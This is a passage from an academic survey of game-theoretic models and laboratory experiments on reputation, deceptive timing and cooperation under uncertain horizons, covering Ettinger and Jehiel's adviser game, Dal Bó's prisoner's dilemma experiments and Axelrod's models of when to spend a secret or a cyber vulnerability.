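In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) study a related game in which the receiver of the advice has the hidden motive. An adviser reports a state of 0 or 1, and the receiver may secretly prefer an action a fixed amount *b* above the state. If she ever acts on this bias, the adviser learns of it and stops giving useful information. Hiding the bias lowers her payoff by *b*² times the period's weight. Losing the information lowers it by a quarter of each later period's weight, because she then has to guess. With two periods, she is indifferent between hiding the bias and acting on it in the first period when the second weighs 4*b*² times as much as the first.

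In this model one of the players chooses the weights. When the bias *b* is above one half, the adviser does best if the stakes grow by a factor of 4*b*² each period. The receiver also does best with this arrangement if the prior chance that she is biased is high enough. Atakan and colleagues illustrate it with ten periods, a bias of 1 and a 90% prior chance that the receiver is biased. Each decision then weighs four times as much as the one before, and their formulas put about three quarters of all the stakes on the last. A biased receiver always hides her bias in the first six periods, so the adviser learns nothing from those decisions. At a 90% prior this path is not the best one for her, because she would prefer the first six decisions to carry no weight and so lose nothing by hiding her bias. The adviser's belief that she is unbiased begins to rise only in the last four periods, from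 0.10 to 0.125, then 0.25, then 0.50, so after nine faultless decisions the adviser still thinks she is as likely to be biased as not.

### The game in the laboratory

Between 2007 and 2019, Ettinger and Jehiel had 417 people, mostly undergraduates in Paris, play the adviser game in 23 sessions. Ten sessions used the main version. In each, eight people played dishonest advisers, two computer programs played honest ones, and ten people played receivers. The participants played the twenty-period game five times, and the computer drew new pairs each time. Payoffs depended only on points, and the average participant earned about 15 euros.

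The experimenters made two unusual choices. They required each human adviser to tell nine, ten or eleven lies over the twenty periods, so advisers could decide when to lie but had little choice about whether to. They also did not tell receivers the advisers' payoffs. Receivers knew that one adviser in five was a truthful machine and that human advisers lied half the time on average, but they had to work out what a human adviser wanted. Ettinger and Jehiel defend the second choice by arguing that people outside the laboratory seldom know each other's payoffs and must infer them from behaviour.

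Ettinger and Jehiel call it the *deceptive tactic* when an adviser tells the truth in the first four periods and lies in the fifth. In equilibrium, dishonest advisers use it 14% of the time, but the human advisers used it 28% of the time. Over the first five periods it earned an average of 361 points, on a scale that multiplies the game's payoffs by a hundred, while advisers who lied earlier earned 292. To have more data, Ettinger and Jehiel included in the 361 what the machines would have earned by lying in period 5. The average for people alone was 360.

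In a mixed equilibrium, every tactic in use earns the same, because players would drop any that earned less. Here that would be about 238 points. Both groups of advisers earned more, so the receivers lost points in more than one way.

Receivers reacted sensibly to a lie. Once they had seen one, their average distance was 0.475, close to the 0.5 of a pure guess. While they had seen no lies, their average distance fell slowly from 0.33 in period 1 to a little under 0.29 in period 5, then dropped to 0.11 by period 9 and settled around 0.075. In most periods, these receivers were more suspicious than the advisers' behavior warranted. Some suspicion remained even after fifteen or eighteen true messages in a row, although no human adviser had enough true messages available to send more than eleven.

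The exception was the one period where suspicion would have helped the receivers. In 212 of the 500 pairings, the receiver had heard four true messages before the key period. These included all 100 pairings with machines, so 112 of the receivers were facing a person, and almost all of those people then lied. The chance of a lie was slightly over one half, and the best distance was about the same, but the receivers' average distance barely changed from the period before.

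Deceivers even outnumbered the truthful machines. This cannot happen in equilibrium, because receivers who understood it would tend to act against the message, and lying would no longer benefit the sender.

The average combines two main kinds of receiver. Ettinger and Jehiel sorted the 212 cases by how the distance changed over the first five periods. In 57%, the receiver followed the adviser more and more closely through period 5, the key period. In 24%, the receiver grew more trusting until period 4 and then drew back in period 5, as the equilibrium requires. Over the five periods, receivers who drew back could expect 695 points, and those who kept growing more trusting could expect 615.

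### An average applied to every period

Ettinger and Jehiel explain these results with the *analogy-based sequential equilibrium*, a solution they had developed earlier. In it, some players are rational in the usual sense and others are *coarse*, meaning they treat different situations as one and expect the average behaviour in each. A coarse receiver knows that human advisers lie half the time, and so expects a human adviser to lie with probability one half in every period, whatever has happened before.

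Such a receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly to the wrong likelihoods. It thinks each true message is twice as probable from a machine as from a person, so the odds that it faces a machine double after each one. Starting from a one-in-five chance of a machine, it puts the chance of a lie at 0.40 in the first period, then 0.33, 0.25, 0.17 and, in the key period, 0.10. The average lie rate it relies on is accurate, but the lies are not spread evenly, and a rational adviser that has sent four true messages is about to lie in the key period.

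Coarse advisers make a corresponding mistake. They do not see that a lie today changes how the receiver will treat them tomorrow, so they lie or tell the truth at random. A rational adviser always uses the deceptive tactic, which works because most receivers are coarse. A rational receiver copies the coarse ones for four periods so the adviser does not notice the difference, then chooses a distance of 0.5 in the key period.

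Ettinger and Jehiel estimated the share of rational players from how often advisers used the deceptive tactic, which was 28%. If every rational adviser uses the tactic and one in 32 coarse advisers uses it by chance, about a quarter of advisers are rational. The model's match with the advisers' behavior is therefore weak evidence, since the share was derived from that behavior. The receivers' behavior is a better test. With the same share, the model implies that a quarter of receivers should turn cautious in the key period, and 24% did.

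If three in four receivers are coarse, the deceptive tactic should earn 371 points, close to the 361 observed. Advisers who lie early should earn 235 but earned 292. Ettinger and Jehiel attribute the extra points to receivers who tried to outguess the adviser after seeing a lie. An adviser who lies half the time earns 1/4 + (*d* − 1/2)² per unit of weight, where *d* is the receiver's distance from the message, so the adviser earns more as *d* moves away from 1/2 in either direction.

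In four additional sessions, receivers estimated in each period how likely it was that their adviser was a machine. The trusting receivers treated a true message in period 4 as evidence of a machine but gave no special weight to one in period 5. The cautious receivers hardly changed their estimates after a true message in period 4 but became much more confident that the adviser was a machine after one in period 5. The cautious group was right, because human advisers who had not yet lied rarely did so in period 4 and nearly always did so in period 5.

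Several rival explanations do worse. If receivers had only started with a different belief about how many advisers were honest, they should still have drawn back in the key period. If everybody had overlooked the weight of period 5, the deceptive tactic should have been rarer than the equilibrium rate of 14%. Ettinger and Jehiel also considered *level-k* reasoning, in which each player assumes that the others reason one step less deeply. It correctly predicts some deceivers. But it also predicts receivers who expect a lie and choose a distance of 0.8, and advisers who foresee this and tell the truth in the key period, and almost nobody in the data did either.

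### Changing one thing at a time

Other sessions each changed one feature of the game. For each version, the table shows how often the deceptive tactic occurs in the sequential equilibrium, in the coarse-reasoning model with a quarter of players rational, and in the laboratory. The last column gives the share of receivers who drew back at the key period.

| Version | Sequential equilibrium | Coarse-reasoning model | Observed | Receivers who drew back |
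|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 14% | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| One adviser in ten is a machine | 7.5% | 27% | 25% | 25% |
| Key period has weight 10 | 18% | 27% | 19% | 30% |
| Receivers know the advisers' payoffs | 14% | 27% | 19% | 25% |
| Advisers may lie as often as they like | 14% | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Game stops after period 5 | 14% | 27% | 5% | 18% |

The version with fewer machines separates the two theories most clearly. Halving the share of honest advisers should make deception much less attractive to an adviser who faces rational receivers, but the frequency of deception barely changed. Another version addresses the worry that the design forced advisers to lie. When they could choose how often to lie, they lied in 46% of periods and used the deceptive tactic exactly as often as before.

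The other rows are less favourable to the coarse-reasoning model than Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge. With a key period of weight 10, the observed 19% is almost exactly the equilibrium frequency. Ettinger and Jehiel stress that the frequency fell when the weight doubled, whereas in equilibrium it rises. They suggest that a heavier period discourages advisers by catching the receivers' attention. That may be right, but this effect is not part of the coarse-reasoning model. When receivers knew the advisers' payoffs, the observed 19% was significantly above the equilibrium frequency of 14%, but still closer to it than to the coarse-reasoning prediction of 27%.

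The evidence against the sequential equilibrium is stronger for receivers. In equilibrium, every receiver who sees a clean record should draw back at the key period, but no more than 30% did so in any version.

The deceptive tactic almost disappeared in the version that stops after the key period, and neither theory explains why. The last fifteen periods are irrelevant to the equilibrium, and they should not change the frequency of deception in the coarse-reasoning model either. In 46 of the 240 games with human advisers, the adviser still had a clean record at the start of period 4, and 46% of those advisers lied in that period. The other 25 reached period 5 with a clean record, and only 48% of them lied there, about what random choice would produce.

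Half of the players who had the chance to betray in the final and heaviest period did not, although any theory of betrayal predicts that a dishonest player would. This was a serious mistake, because the receivers' average distance in that period was about 0.38, which made a lie worth 120 points more than the truth, and there was no later period in which a reputation could help.

Ettinger and Jehiel suggest in the 2016 version of their paper that advisers may have thought receivers less likely to reason naively when the key period was also the last. They acknowledge that their model does not explain the result. The result gives reason to doubt any confident forecast that people will betray on the date the theory predicts. It also suggests that the long stretch of less important periods after the key period, though strategically irrelevant, greatly changed how people saw the game.

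### Learning from having been deceived

Receivers in the main version seem to have learned from being deceived, even though the overall share who trusted was 56% in both the first two games and the fifth. In the fourth and fifth games, 30% of those who had met a deceiver drew back at the key period, compared with 3% of those who had not. Because the computer paired players at random, the difference is hard to attribute to the kind of person who gets deceived, although the groups were small.

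Receivers learned the lesson more easily when they knew the advisers' payoffs. In those sessions, 60% of receivers who had met a deceiver drew back in the last two games, compared with 17% of those who had not. Deception lost its advantage at the same time. It earned 375 and 386 points in the first two games, against 298 and 257 for other tactics, but from the third game on the payoffs were too close to tell apart. The equilibrium, in which all tactics earn the same, is therefore a better description of experienced receivers who know the advisers' motives than of newcomers.

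How far the coarse-reasoning model applies outside the laboratory depends partly on what newcomers are told. The experimenters told receivers the average lie rate, the one number a coarse reasoner needs, but not how the lies were distributed over time. Ettinger and Jehiel think this is realistic, because people often know how common dishonesty is overall without knowing when it occurs. They add that newcomers keep replacing experienced people, so a tactic that works only on newcomers can keep working.

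## When nobody knows which period is the last

In the games so far, both sides knew how many periods there were and, in the adviser game, which one mattered most. Many real dealings have no schedule known in advance, because a customer may move away, a firm may close, or a government may lose office.

When each player knows what the other is like, uncertainty about which period is the last can sustain cooperation that would collapse if the last period were known. But when one player may be secretly dishonest, uncertainty about whether the game will continue makes the dishonest type betray sooner.

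### A random end between players of known type

In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from an experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó, mutual cooperation pays each player 65 points and mutual defection pays each 35. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 100, and the cooperator gets 10. After every round, a die roll determines whether the game continues, which it does with probability *c*. Both players follow a strategy called *grim*, cooperating until somebody defects and defecting in every round after that.

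Defecting gains a player 35 points in the current round (100 instead of 65) and loses 30 points in each later round (35 instead of 65). If another round follows each one with probability *c*, the average number of later rounds is *c*/(1 − *c*). When *c* is 3/4, the player can expect three more rounds, so the average loss is 90 points and defecting leaves the player worse off. When *c* is 1/2, the player can expect one more round, so the average loss is 30 points and defecting leaves the player better off.

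This comparison is the same in round 1 and in round 100, because when *c* is 3/4 the players always expect three more rounds on average. In a game of exactly four rounds, they also expect three more at the start, but then two, one and none. Backward induction starts from a round known in advance to be the last, and the random game has no such round.

A random end makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. If two players each expect the other to defect in every round, neither has a reason to cooperate, no matter how likely another round is.

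The unravelling returns if everybody knows the maximum number of rounds. Suppose the die roll stays the same, but the game stops after round 1,000 at the latest. With *c* at 3/4, the chance of reaching round 1,000 is about one in 10¹²⁵. Both players would still defect in that round, so their choices in round 999 could not affect what follows, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

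### Knowing the length, but not together

*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes that every Nash equilibrium of a game with a fixed number of rounds leads to defection in every round, even if empty threats are allowed. To explain cooperation between players of known type, a theorist therefore has to change what the players know about the game's length.

As the paper shows, the change can be very small. Its author, the game theorist Abraham Neyman, proved a stronger version in *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999), where the players' knowledge of the number of rounds, *T*, is almost perfect:

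- They always know *T* to within a fixed margin.
- With probability 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is small, they know *T* exactly, and this knowledge is mutual of order *εT*.
- The deviation of *T* from its average is exponentially small.

Knowledge is mutual of order one if both players have it, of order two if both also know that the other has it, and so on. Common knowledge is mutual of every order. Backward induction needs one more order for each round it moves back. To rule out cooperation in the last round, a player only has to know that it is the last. To rule it out one round earlier, the player must also know that the other player knows this. In a game of 1,000 rounds with *ε* at 1%, the players have mutual knowledge of order ten. By this rough reasoning, the induction can rule out cooperation in only about the last ten rounds.

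Neyman's theorem applies to any one-shot game and to any outcome, cooperative or not, that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. For each such outcome, there is an equilibrium without empty threats that comes close to it. The theorem therefore shows that rational players can cooperate, but it does not imply that they will.

The last period can be uncertain even when each player knows exactly when they will leave. In Salmi's *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (2024), two partners decide in each period whether to work or shirk. In a simple case, working lowers the worker's payoff by 1 and raises the other partner's by 2. Each partner privately knows their own leaving date, and the partnership ends when the first one leaves. From one period to the next, each partner stays with probability *δ*, independently of the other.

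Suppose both partners work until somebody shirks, and shirk without provocation only in their own last period. Consider a partner who has two periods left:

1. Working now costs 1.
2. If this partner shirks now, the other will shirk in the next period.
3. If this partner works now, the other will work in the next period, unless it is the other's last as well. The chance that the other stays beyond it is *δ*².
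4. Working therefore pays if 2*δ*² is at least 1, which means that *δ* is at least 0.71.

The same condition would apply if neither partner knew when either of them would leave. Private knowledge of a leaving date ends cooperation only in the partnership's last period, when the partner who is leaving shirks while the other still works.

The plan fails if the partners are likely to leave together. Salmi assumes that the two departure dates coincide with probability *α* and are otherwise independent. A partner with two periods left then suspects that the other also has two left and so will shirk in the next period whatever happens now. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, the simple plan can be an equilibrium only if *α* is below one third.

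Salmi's main result is that cooperation can survive even when *α* is close to 1. The partners work for a long time and begin to mix working with shirking as their own dates approach, and their average payoff approaches that of full cooperation as the expected length grows. Salmi suggests that organisations facing a restructuring may therefore prefer to inform employees privately. The result supports cooperation less strongly than the simple plan does, because the partners must mix with exactly the right probabilities and could also settle on an equilibrium in which both always shirk.

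Salmi's model also gives another possible explanation for the laboratory finding that experienced players defect earlier and earlier before a known end. In its equilibrium, players start defecting earlier when they are more likely to have the same information about the end. After several such games, players may become surer that their opponent is also counting the rounds.

### Dice and fixed rounds in the laboratory

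Earlier experiments on random endings had produced contradictory results, and they lacked a comparison that Dal Bó (2005) added in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*. People who cooperate more when the continuation probability is higher may be responding to the prospect of a future or merely to a longer game. Dal Bó therefore paired each random game with a fixed game of the same expected length. Continuation probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 3/4 give one, two and four rounds on average, so other participants played exactly one, two or four rounds.

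The participants were 390 undergraduates in Los Angeles. In the random games, a participant publicly rolled a four-sided die after each round. Nobody faced the same opponent in more than one game, and the pairing ensured that how someone played could not affect them later through other players. Participants played several games under each set of rules, and Dal Bó set aside the first three, in which people were still learning. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) list his overall rates for comparison with language models they tested with the same design.

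| Expected number of rounds | Cooperation in all rounds, random end | Cooperation in all rounds, fixed end | Cooperation in round 1, random end | Cooperation in round 1, fixed end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 10.3% | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 27.4% | 10.1% | 30.9% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 37.6% | 21.4% | 46.2% | 34.6% |

Cooperation rates in single-round games were almost the same, so the two groups were about equally cooperative to begin with. With an expected length of four rounds, the random ending raised cooperation by 16 percentage points overall and by 12 in the first round. The first-round figure is the fairer test, since both groups then expected the same number of later rounds. In round four, 35% cooperated under the random ending, compared with 11% of those who knew it was the last round, which is about the rate in a single-round game.

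Participants could have cooperated more because they overestimated how long a random game would last. Dal Bó ran an additional experiment to check this, and 93% of the estimates were at or below the correct length.

He also tested a second version of the game, in which mutual cooperation paid 75 and mutual defection 45, with the other payoffs unchanged. A defector in this version gains 25 at once and loses 30 in each later round, so when the continuation probability is 1/2, cooperation is an equilibrium here but not in the first version. As the theory predicts, cooperation was more common in the second version, where both players cooperated in 19% of rounds, compared with 3% in the first.

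The theory is less good at predicting how many people will take the opportunity to cooperate. With a continuation probability of 3/4, where cooperation was an equilibrium in both versions, both players still defected in almost half of all rounds. Earlier play also mattered. With a probability of 1/2, cooperation was 38% among people who had just played the games with a probability of 3/4 and 15% among those who had just played single rounds. Dal Bó's later experiment with Guillaume Fréchette, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave each person between 23 and 77 games under the same rules. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as people gained experience, which indicates that cooperation must be an equilibrium to last, but not that being an equilibrium is enough.

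Other experiments gave players private information about a fixed end. In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), one player received the true number of rounds and the other a number five too low, and neither knew which they had. A player who saw 20 knew that the game would last 20 or 25 rounds and that the opponent had seen 15 or 25. An opponent who had seen 25 would think 30 rounds possible, and so on upwards, so the players had no common last round from which to reason. Many players cooperated beyond the number of rounds they had been given.

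The economist Lisa Bruttel examined pairs who chose not to learn how long their game would last. These pairs avoided the usual drop in cooperation at the end, but their cooperation declined faster in the middle of the game, especially when they did not know that the other player had also chosen ignorance. Players who made this choice may have differed from those who wanted to know. Still, the result suggests that hiding the last round may shift some defections to earlier rounds instead of preventing them.

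### When the later period may never come

The players in these games had no hidden types. Adding a hidden dishonest type gives the continuation probability another role, which is easiest to see in the two-period adviser game. As before, the adviser is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, the first period has weight 1, and the second has weight *w*. Now the second period takes place only with probability *c*, and both sides know this.

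Let *p* again be the chance that a dishonest adviser lies at once. The second period was worth *w*/4 to an adviser already exposed and *w*/(2 − *p*)² to one that had waited. Each amount now arrives only with probability *c*, so the condition for mixing is the old one with *c* × *w* in place of *w*:

1 − *p* = *c* × *w* [1/(2 − *p*)² − 1/4]

The following figures are for *w* = 5. Like those for the original two-period game, they were calculated from the rules of the adviser game.

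| Chance that the second period comes | Effective weight, *c* × *w* | Share of dishonest advisers that wait | Likelihood ratio of a true first message | Belief in honesty after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 63% | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 49% | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 32% | 3.1 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 13% | 7.6 | 0.88 |

As the second period becomes less likely, fewer dishonest advisers wait for it, and a true first message is better evidence of honesty. If the second period were certain not to come, every dishonest adviser would lie immediately, and a single true message would prove honesty. Only the product of *c* and *w* matters. A period of weight 100 with a one-in-twenty chance has the same effect as a certain period of weight 5, so a small chance of a very important second period can keep a dishonest adviser waiting.

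Impatience has the same effect as doubt about whether there will be a second period. An adviser that values the second period's payoff at half its size lies as early as one that thinks the period has a 50% chance of happening.

A higher continuation probability improves conduct today both in this game and in the prisoner's dilemma. When the players' types are known, this is its only effect. When a player's type is hidden, part of the improvement is preparation for a later betrayal, so good conduct reveals less about that type. Leading the other side to expect a shorter future therefore makes its type easier to learn but reduces cooperation now.

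The calculation assumes that both sides assign the same probability to a second period. Suppose the receiver puts it at 0.2 and thinks the adviser does too, but the adviser knows that a second period is certain. The receiver then chooses distances of 0.34 in the first period and 0.24 in the second, as the third row of the table implies. A dishonest adviser would earn a total of about 1.7 by lying in the first period and about 3.0 by waiting, so every dishonest adviser waits. A true first message is then no evidence of honesty, but it raises the receiver's belief that the adviser is honest from 0.50 to 0.76, and the second message is a lie half the time. A receiver should therefore interpret a clean record using the adviser's forecast of whether the game will continue, which may differ from its own.

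### Records in dealings without an end

The adviser game can go on indefinitely, with equal weights and the same probability of continuing after every period. A dishonest adviser then has no special date to wait for, and it mixes from the first period, as in the twenty-period game with equal weights.

When the game continues after each period with probability 0.9 and the adviser has a one-in-five chance of being honest, a dishonest adviser that has not yet lied will lie with probability 56% in the first period, 61% in the second, 72% in the third and 100% in the fourth. Each true message is evidence of honesty because a dishonest adviser might well have lied. After four true messages the receiver knows that the adviser is honest, one period sooner than in the game known to last twenty periods.

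Having no last period is not enough to produce this result. In the lending game, a dishonest borrower gains 90 by defaulting instead of repaying, and loses 50 in every later period in which it would have had a loan. If the continuation probability is at least 9/14, or about 0.64, there can be an equilibrium in which dishonest borrowers always repay, as honest ones do, because the borrower, unlike the adviser, profits from its reputation in every period. The lender would then learn nothing from repayments.

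Sobel's model assumes that the adviser always sees the state correctly, so one false message proves dishonesty. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) drops this assumption and extends the model to people who have private but unreliable information about asset prices and can profit by distorting what they announce. When a forecast fails, the public cannot tell whether the forecaster lied or was mistaken. Benabou and Laroque conclude that an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

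Noise can make an adviser's record much weaker evidence of honesty. If advisers misread the state 10% of the time, an honest one sends false messages at that rate. A dishonest one that deliberately reverses its reading 5% of the time sends false messages 14% of the time, because reversing a mistaken reading produces a true message. A receiver who sees 90 true messages and 10 false ones, the typical record of an honest adviser, has to judge which of these two rates produced the record. The table compares this case with 100 true messages from an adviser that never misreads the state, again with a one-in-five initial chance of honesty.

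| Chance that a dishonest adviser lies deliberately in a period | Likelihood ratio, no mistakes, 100 true messages | Belief in honesty | Likelihood ratio, one misreading in ten, 90 true and 10 false messages | Belief in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 38,000 | practically 100% | 12 | 75% |
| 5% | 169 | 98% | 2.1 | 34% |
| 1% | 2.7 | 41% | 1.03 | 21% |

Mistakes slow the detection of a dishonest adviser most when its lies are rare. If the adviser lies half as often, the record needed to reveal the same amount is about twice as long without mistakes but about four times as long with them, because the false messages are harder to distinguish from chance. For a dishonest adviser that lies one time in a hundred, the odds of honesty triple after about 110 true messages if nobody makes mistakes. If advisers misread the state one time in ten, the same change takes a typical honest record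 of about 3,200 messages.

A single false message is also no longer decisive. If a dishonest adviser lies 10% of the time, one false message cuts the odds of honesty by a little under half, and seven true messages restore them. This calculation is for a fixed rate of lying, but a strategic adviser would vary the rate with its reputation and potential gain.

Morris (1997) extends Benabou and Laroque's model and questions the assumption that an honest adviser will always tell the truth. In his example, a social scientist who is not racist honestly holds the same view on one issue as many racists. Recommending it would improve the current policy but lead the policy maker to give less weight to the scientist's later advice. The scientist may therefore hide this view to remain useful, and this incentive remains even if the policy maker later learns that the recommendation was right.

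In Morris's main model, the bad adviser always wants a higher action, so recommending a higher action damages any adviser's reputation. If the current decision is important enough, there is an equilibrium in which the good adviser tells the truth. If it is unimportant enough, no message conveys any information in any equilibrium. But if the bad adviser instead wants the opposite of what the receiver wants, a good adviser improves its reputation by telling the truth. The dishonest type in the adviser game is like this, so it is reasonable to assume there that the honest type tells the truth. That assumption would be less safe for an adviser suspected of a particular bias.

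If a player's type never changes, old evidence about it is as informative as new evidence. Phelan's *Public trust and government betrayal* (2006) lets a government's type change over time. Households cannot observe the type, which follows a *Markov process*, meaning that the chance of a change depends only on the current type. The model reproduces three features of bad policy: governments that betray public trust do so erratically, the public regains its trust only gradually, and a government that has betrayed recently is more likely than others to betray again.

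The timing is erratic for the same reason that the adviser game involves mixing. If households could foresee the date of a betrayal, they would protect themselves, leaving little to gain from it.

The other two features follow from Bayes' rule once types can change. In an illustration simpler than Phelan's model, each period an honest government has a 2% chance of turning dishonest, while a dishonest one has a 5% chance of turning honest and a 20% chance of betraying.

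| Clean periods since the last betrayal | Belief that the government is honest now | Chance of betrayal in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 19% |
| 1 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 39% | 12% |
| 10 | 70% | 6% |
| Very many | 92% | 1.6% |

After a betrayal, households know the government was dishonest, but it may have changed since, so they put the chance that it is honest at 5%. Each period without a betrayal raises this belief a little, until at 92% the chance that an honest government has just turned dishonest cancels the gain from another clean period. A century without a betrayal is therefore hardly better evidence of honesty than a few decades, and neither is much evidence against a change last year.

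## When high stakes arrive unannounced but are recognised

In the adviser game, uncertainty about whether there will be another period makes a dishonest adviser betray sooner. But a player who does not know when the high-stakes period will come can still wait for it, as long as the player recognises it on arrival.

Suppose a fair die sets the weight of each period, the players see the roll when the period begins, and a dishonest player betrays on the first roll of 5 or 6. It betrays in the first period with probability 33%, in the second with probability 22% and in the third with probability 15%. About 2% of such players have still not betrayed after ten periods. Nobody can predict the date of the betrayal, but it never happens at a weight of 4 or less, so a clean record at those weights, however long, has a likelihood ratio of 1 between honest players and dishonest players of this kind.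 One honest act on a roll of 5 or 6 would prove that the player is not of this kind.

### When to spend a secret

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) worked out when such waiting is worthwhile. He considered governments that hold some means of surprising another government, such as a double agent, a broken code, a new weapon or a routine that the opponent has come to rely on. Using it usually risks revealing it, so the government has to decide whether to take that risk now or save the resource for a more important event.

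He illustrated the problem with a die game and gave the average winnings for each stopping rule. The only prices that reproduce his six figures are a $3.50 charge for each roll and a $3 payment, when the player stops, for each pip on the last roll.

| Stop at the first roll of at least | Average prize | Average number of rolls | Average cost of the rolls | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
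| 1 | $10.50 | 1 | $3.50 | $7.00 |
| 2 | $12.00 | 1.2 | $4.20 | $7.80 |
| 3 | $13.50 | 1.5 | $5.25 | $8.25 |
| 4 | $15.00 | 2 | $7.00 | $8.00 |
| 5 | $16.50 | 3 | $10.50 | $6.00 |
| 6 | $18.00 | 6 | $21.00 | −$3.00 |

The best rule is to stop at 3 or more. Under this rule, rolling again is worth $8.25 on average, so a 3, which pays $9, is worth taking, and a 2, which pays $6, is not. Holding out for a 6 loses money because the wait costs more on average than the prize. This is a threshold rule, where the threshold is the point at which the current prize equals the expected value of continuing.

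The calculation maximises average winnings. Axelrod notes that it leaves out risk aversion and the possibility that the player runs out of money while waiting for a good roll. He also assumes that the stakes do not depend on whether the player uses the resource.

He proved that a threshold rule is optimal in his model, but that it need not be in a wider class of models that includes Markov processes, where the present situation affects the chances of what comes next. Suppose a resource works once and never spoils, a period of weight 2 is always followed by a long calm in which nothing matters, and a period of weight 3 is followed half the time by one of weight 10. The holder should then strike at 2 and hold back at 3. An observer who assumed a threshold rule would wrongly conclude from the strike at 2 that the holder would also have struck at 3.

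If the yearly risk of losing the resource is constant, a government is more likely to lose it between one event and the next in peacetime, when events are rare. A government that expects a long peace therefore has a reason to use its resource on lesser matters, such as influencing what weapons the other side buys.

Axelrod concludes that leaders may be too confident in their predictions of an opponent just when the stakes become large. Even careful leaders would make this mistake against an opponent who follows a threshold rule, since they would have tested their predictions mostly when the opponent was holding back. Axelrod also suggests that better technology for observing an opponent may increase the scope for deception. However, he does not recommend general distrust. The sociologist Erving Goffman had written that at high enough stakes it may seem that nothing ought to be trusted, and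 Axelrod replied that something has to be trusted.

### Two chances of survival

Thirty-five years later, Axelrod and Iliev's *Timing of cyber conflict* extended the model to attacks on computer systems. An attacker may know of a flaw in the target's software that the target has not found. Using the flaw may expose it, but if the attacker waits, the target may find and repair it anyway.

They describe the resource by two probabilities:

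- *Stealth*, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- *Persistence*, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does not use it now.

The attacker sees the present stakes and knows how likely each level of stakes is in general, but not when any level will occur. Let *T* be the threshold, *F* the chance that the stakes in a given year reach it, and *G* the average stakes in the years when they do. Let *r* be the present worth of a dollar to be received next year, which is 0.90 in their examples. The value *V* of holding the resource is then

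*V* = *F*(*G* + *rSV*) + (1 − *F*)*rPV*

In a year when the attacker uses the resource, it gains the stakes and keeps the resource with probability *S*. In any other year it gains nothing and keeps the resource with probability *P*. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = *FG* / [(1 − *rP*) + *Fr*(*P* − *S*)]

The table gives the best thresholds when the stakes are a die roll from 1 to 6.

| Persistence | Stealth | Best threshold | Value of the resource |
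|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 3.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 4.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 4.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 7.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 12.50 |

Both qualities make the resource more valuable, but they move the threshold in opposite directions. The reason appears when the attacker compares its two options at stakes *s*. Using the resource brings *s* + *rSV*, and holding it brings *rPV*. Using it is therefore better when

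*s* ≥ *r*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The right side is the expected loss from using the resource, which is the extra chance of losing it multiplied by its discounted value. With Persistence at 0.8 and Stealth at 0.4, this is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so the attacker waits for stakes of at least 3. Higher Persistence raises both the extra risk and the value of the resource, so the attacker becomes more patient.

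Higher Stealth raises the value but reduces the extra risk, and the second effect always wins. To see why, let *t* stand for the right side of the condition. The holder can always count on *rPV*, and it gains *s* − *t* on top of that whenever the stakes exceed *t*. So *V*(1 − *rP*) equals the average excess of the stakes over *t*, counting years below *t* as zero. Replacing *V* by *t*/[*r*(*P* − *S*)] gives

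*t* × (1 − *rP*) / [*r*(*P* − *S*)] = average excess of the stakes over *t*

As *t* rises, the left side rises and the right side falls, so only one value of *t* satisfies the equation. Higher Stealth makes the fraction larger, so *t* must fall to keep the two sides equal, while higher Persistence makes the fraction smaller, so *t* must rise.

The best threshold also depends on the spread of the stakes. With Persistence 0.8 and Stealth 0.4, changing the stakes from 1 to 6 to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 moves the best threshold from the third-lowest level (3) to the fourth-lowest (8). If the stakes never vary, the best policy is to use the resource at once and as often as possible.

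A dishonest adviser is an extreme case of this model. One lie destroys its reputation, so its Stealth is zero. Its Persistence is the continuation probability. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate, since an attacker may already have what it needs and be waiting for higher stakes.

### What counts as high stakes

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that the stakes in this model are "too poorly defined to be of any use". They argue that people in a polarised political setting regard every situation as high-stakes. They also think the model mixes up the stakes with the gain, and that the two could be a single estimate.

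Their other objections concern time. The model draws the stakes independently each year, but in reality tomorrow's stakes depend on today's. They add that a threshold specifies how large an event must be, while the decision maker needed to know on what date to act. The model also omits losses after discovery, such as the diplomatic harm when Germany learned that the United States had allegedly tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. This omission may encourage attackers to strike early and often.

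The last objection is fair, and the first is serious for anyone who wants to predict a particular attack, because an outsider who does not know how the attacker ranks events cannot tell which event will reach the threshold. The objection about dates is weaker, because if the stakes do not depend on time, no rule could name a date in advance, and the threshold still implies an average wait of 1/*F* years. Axelrod and Iliev also mentioned that stakes might depend on earlier events but left that case aside.

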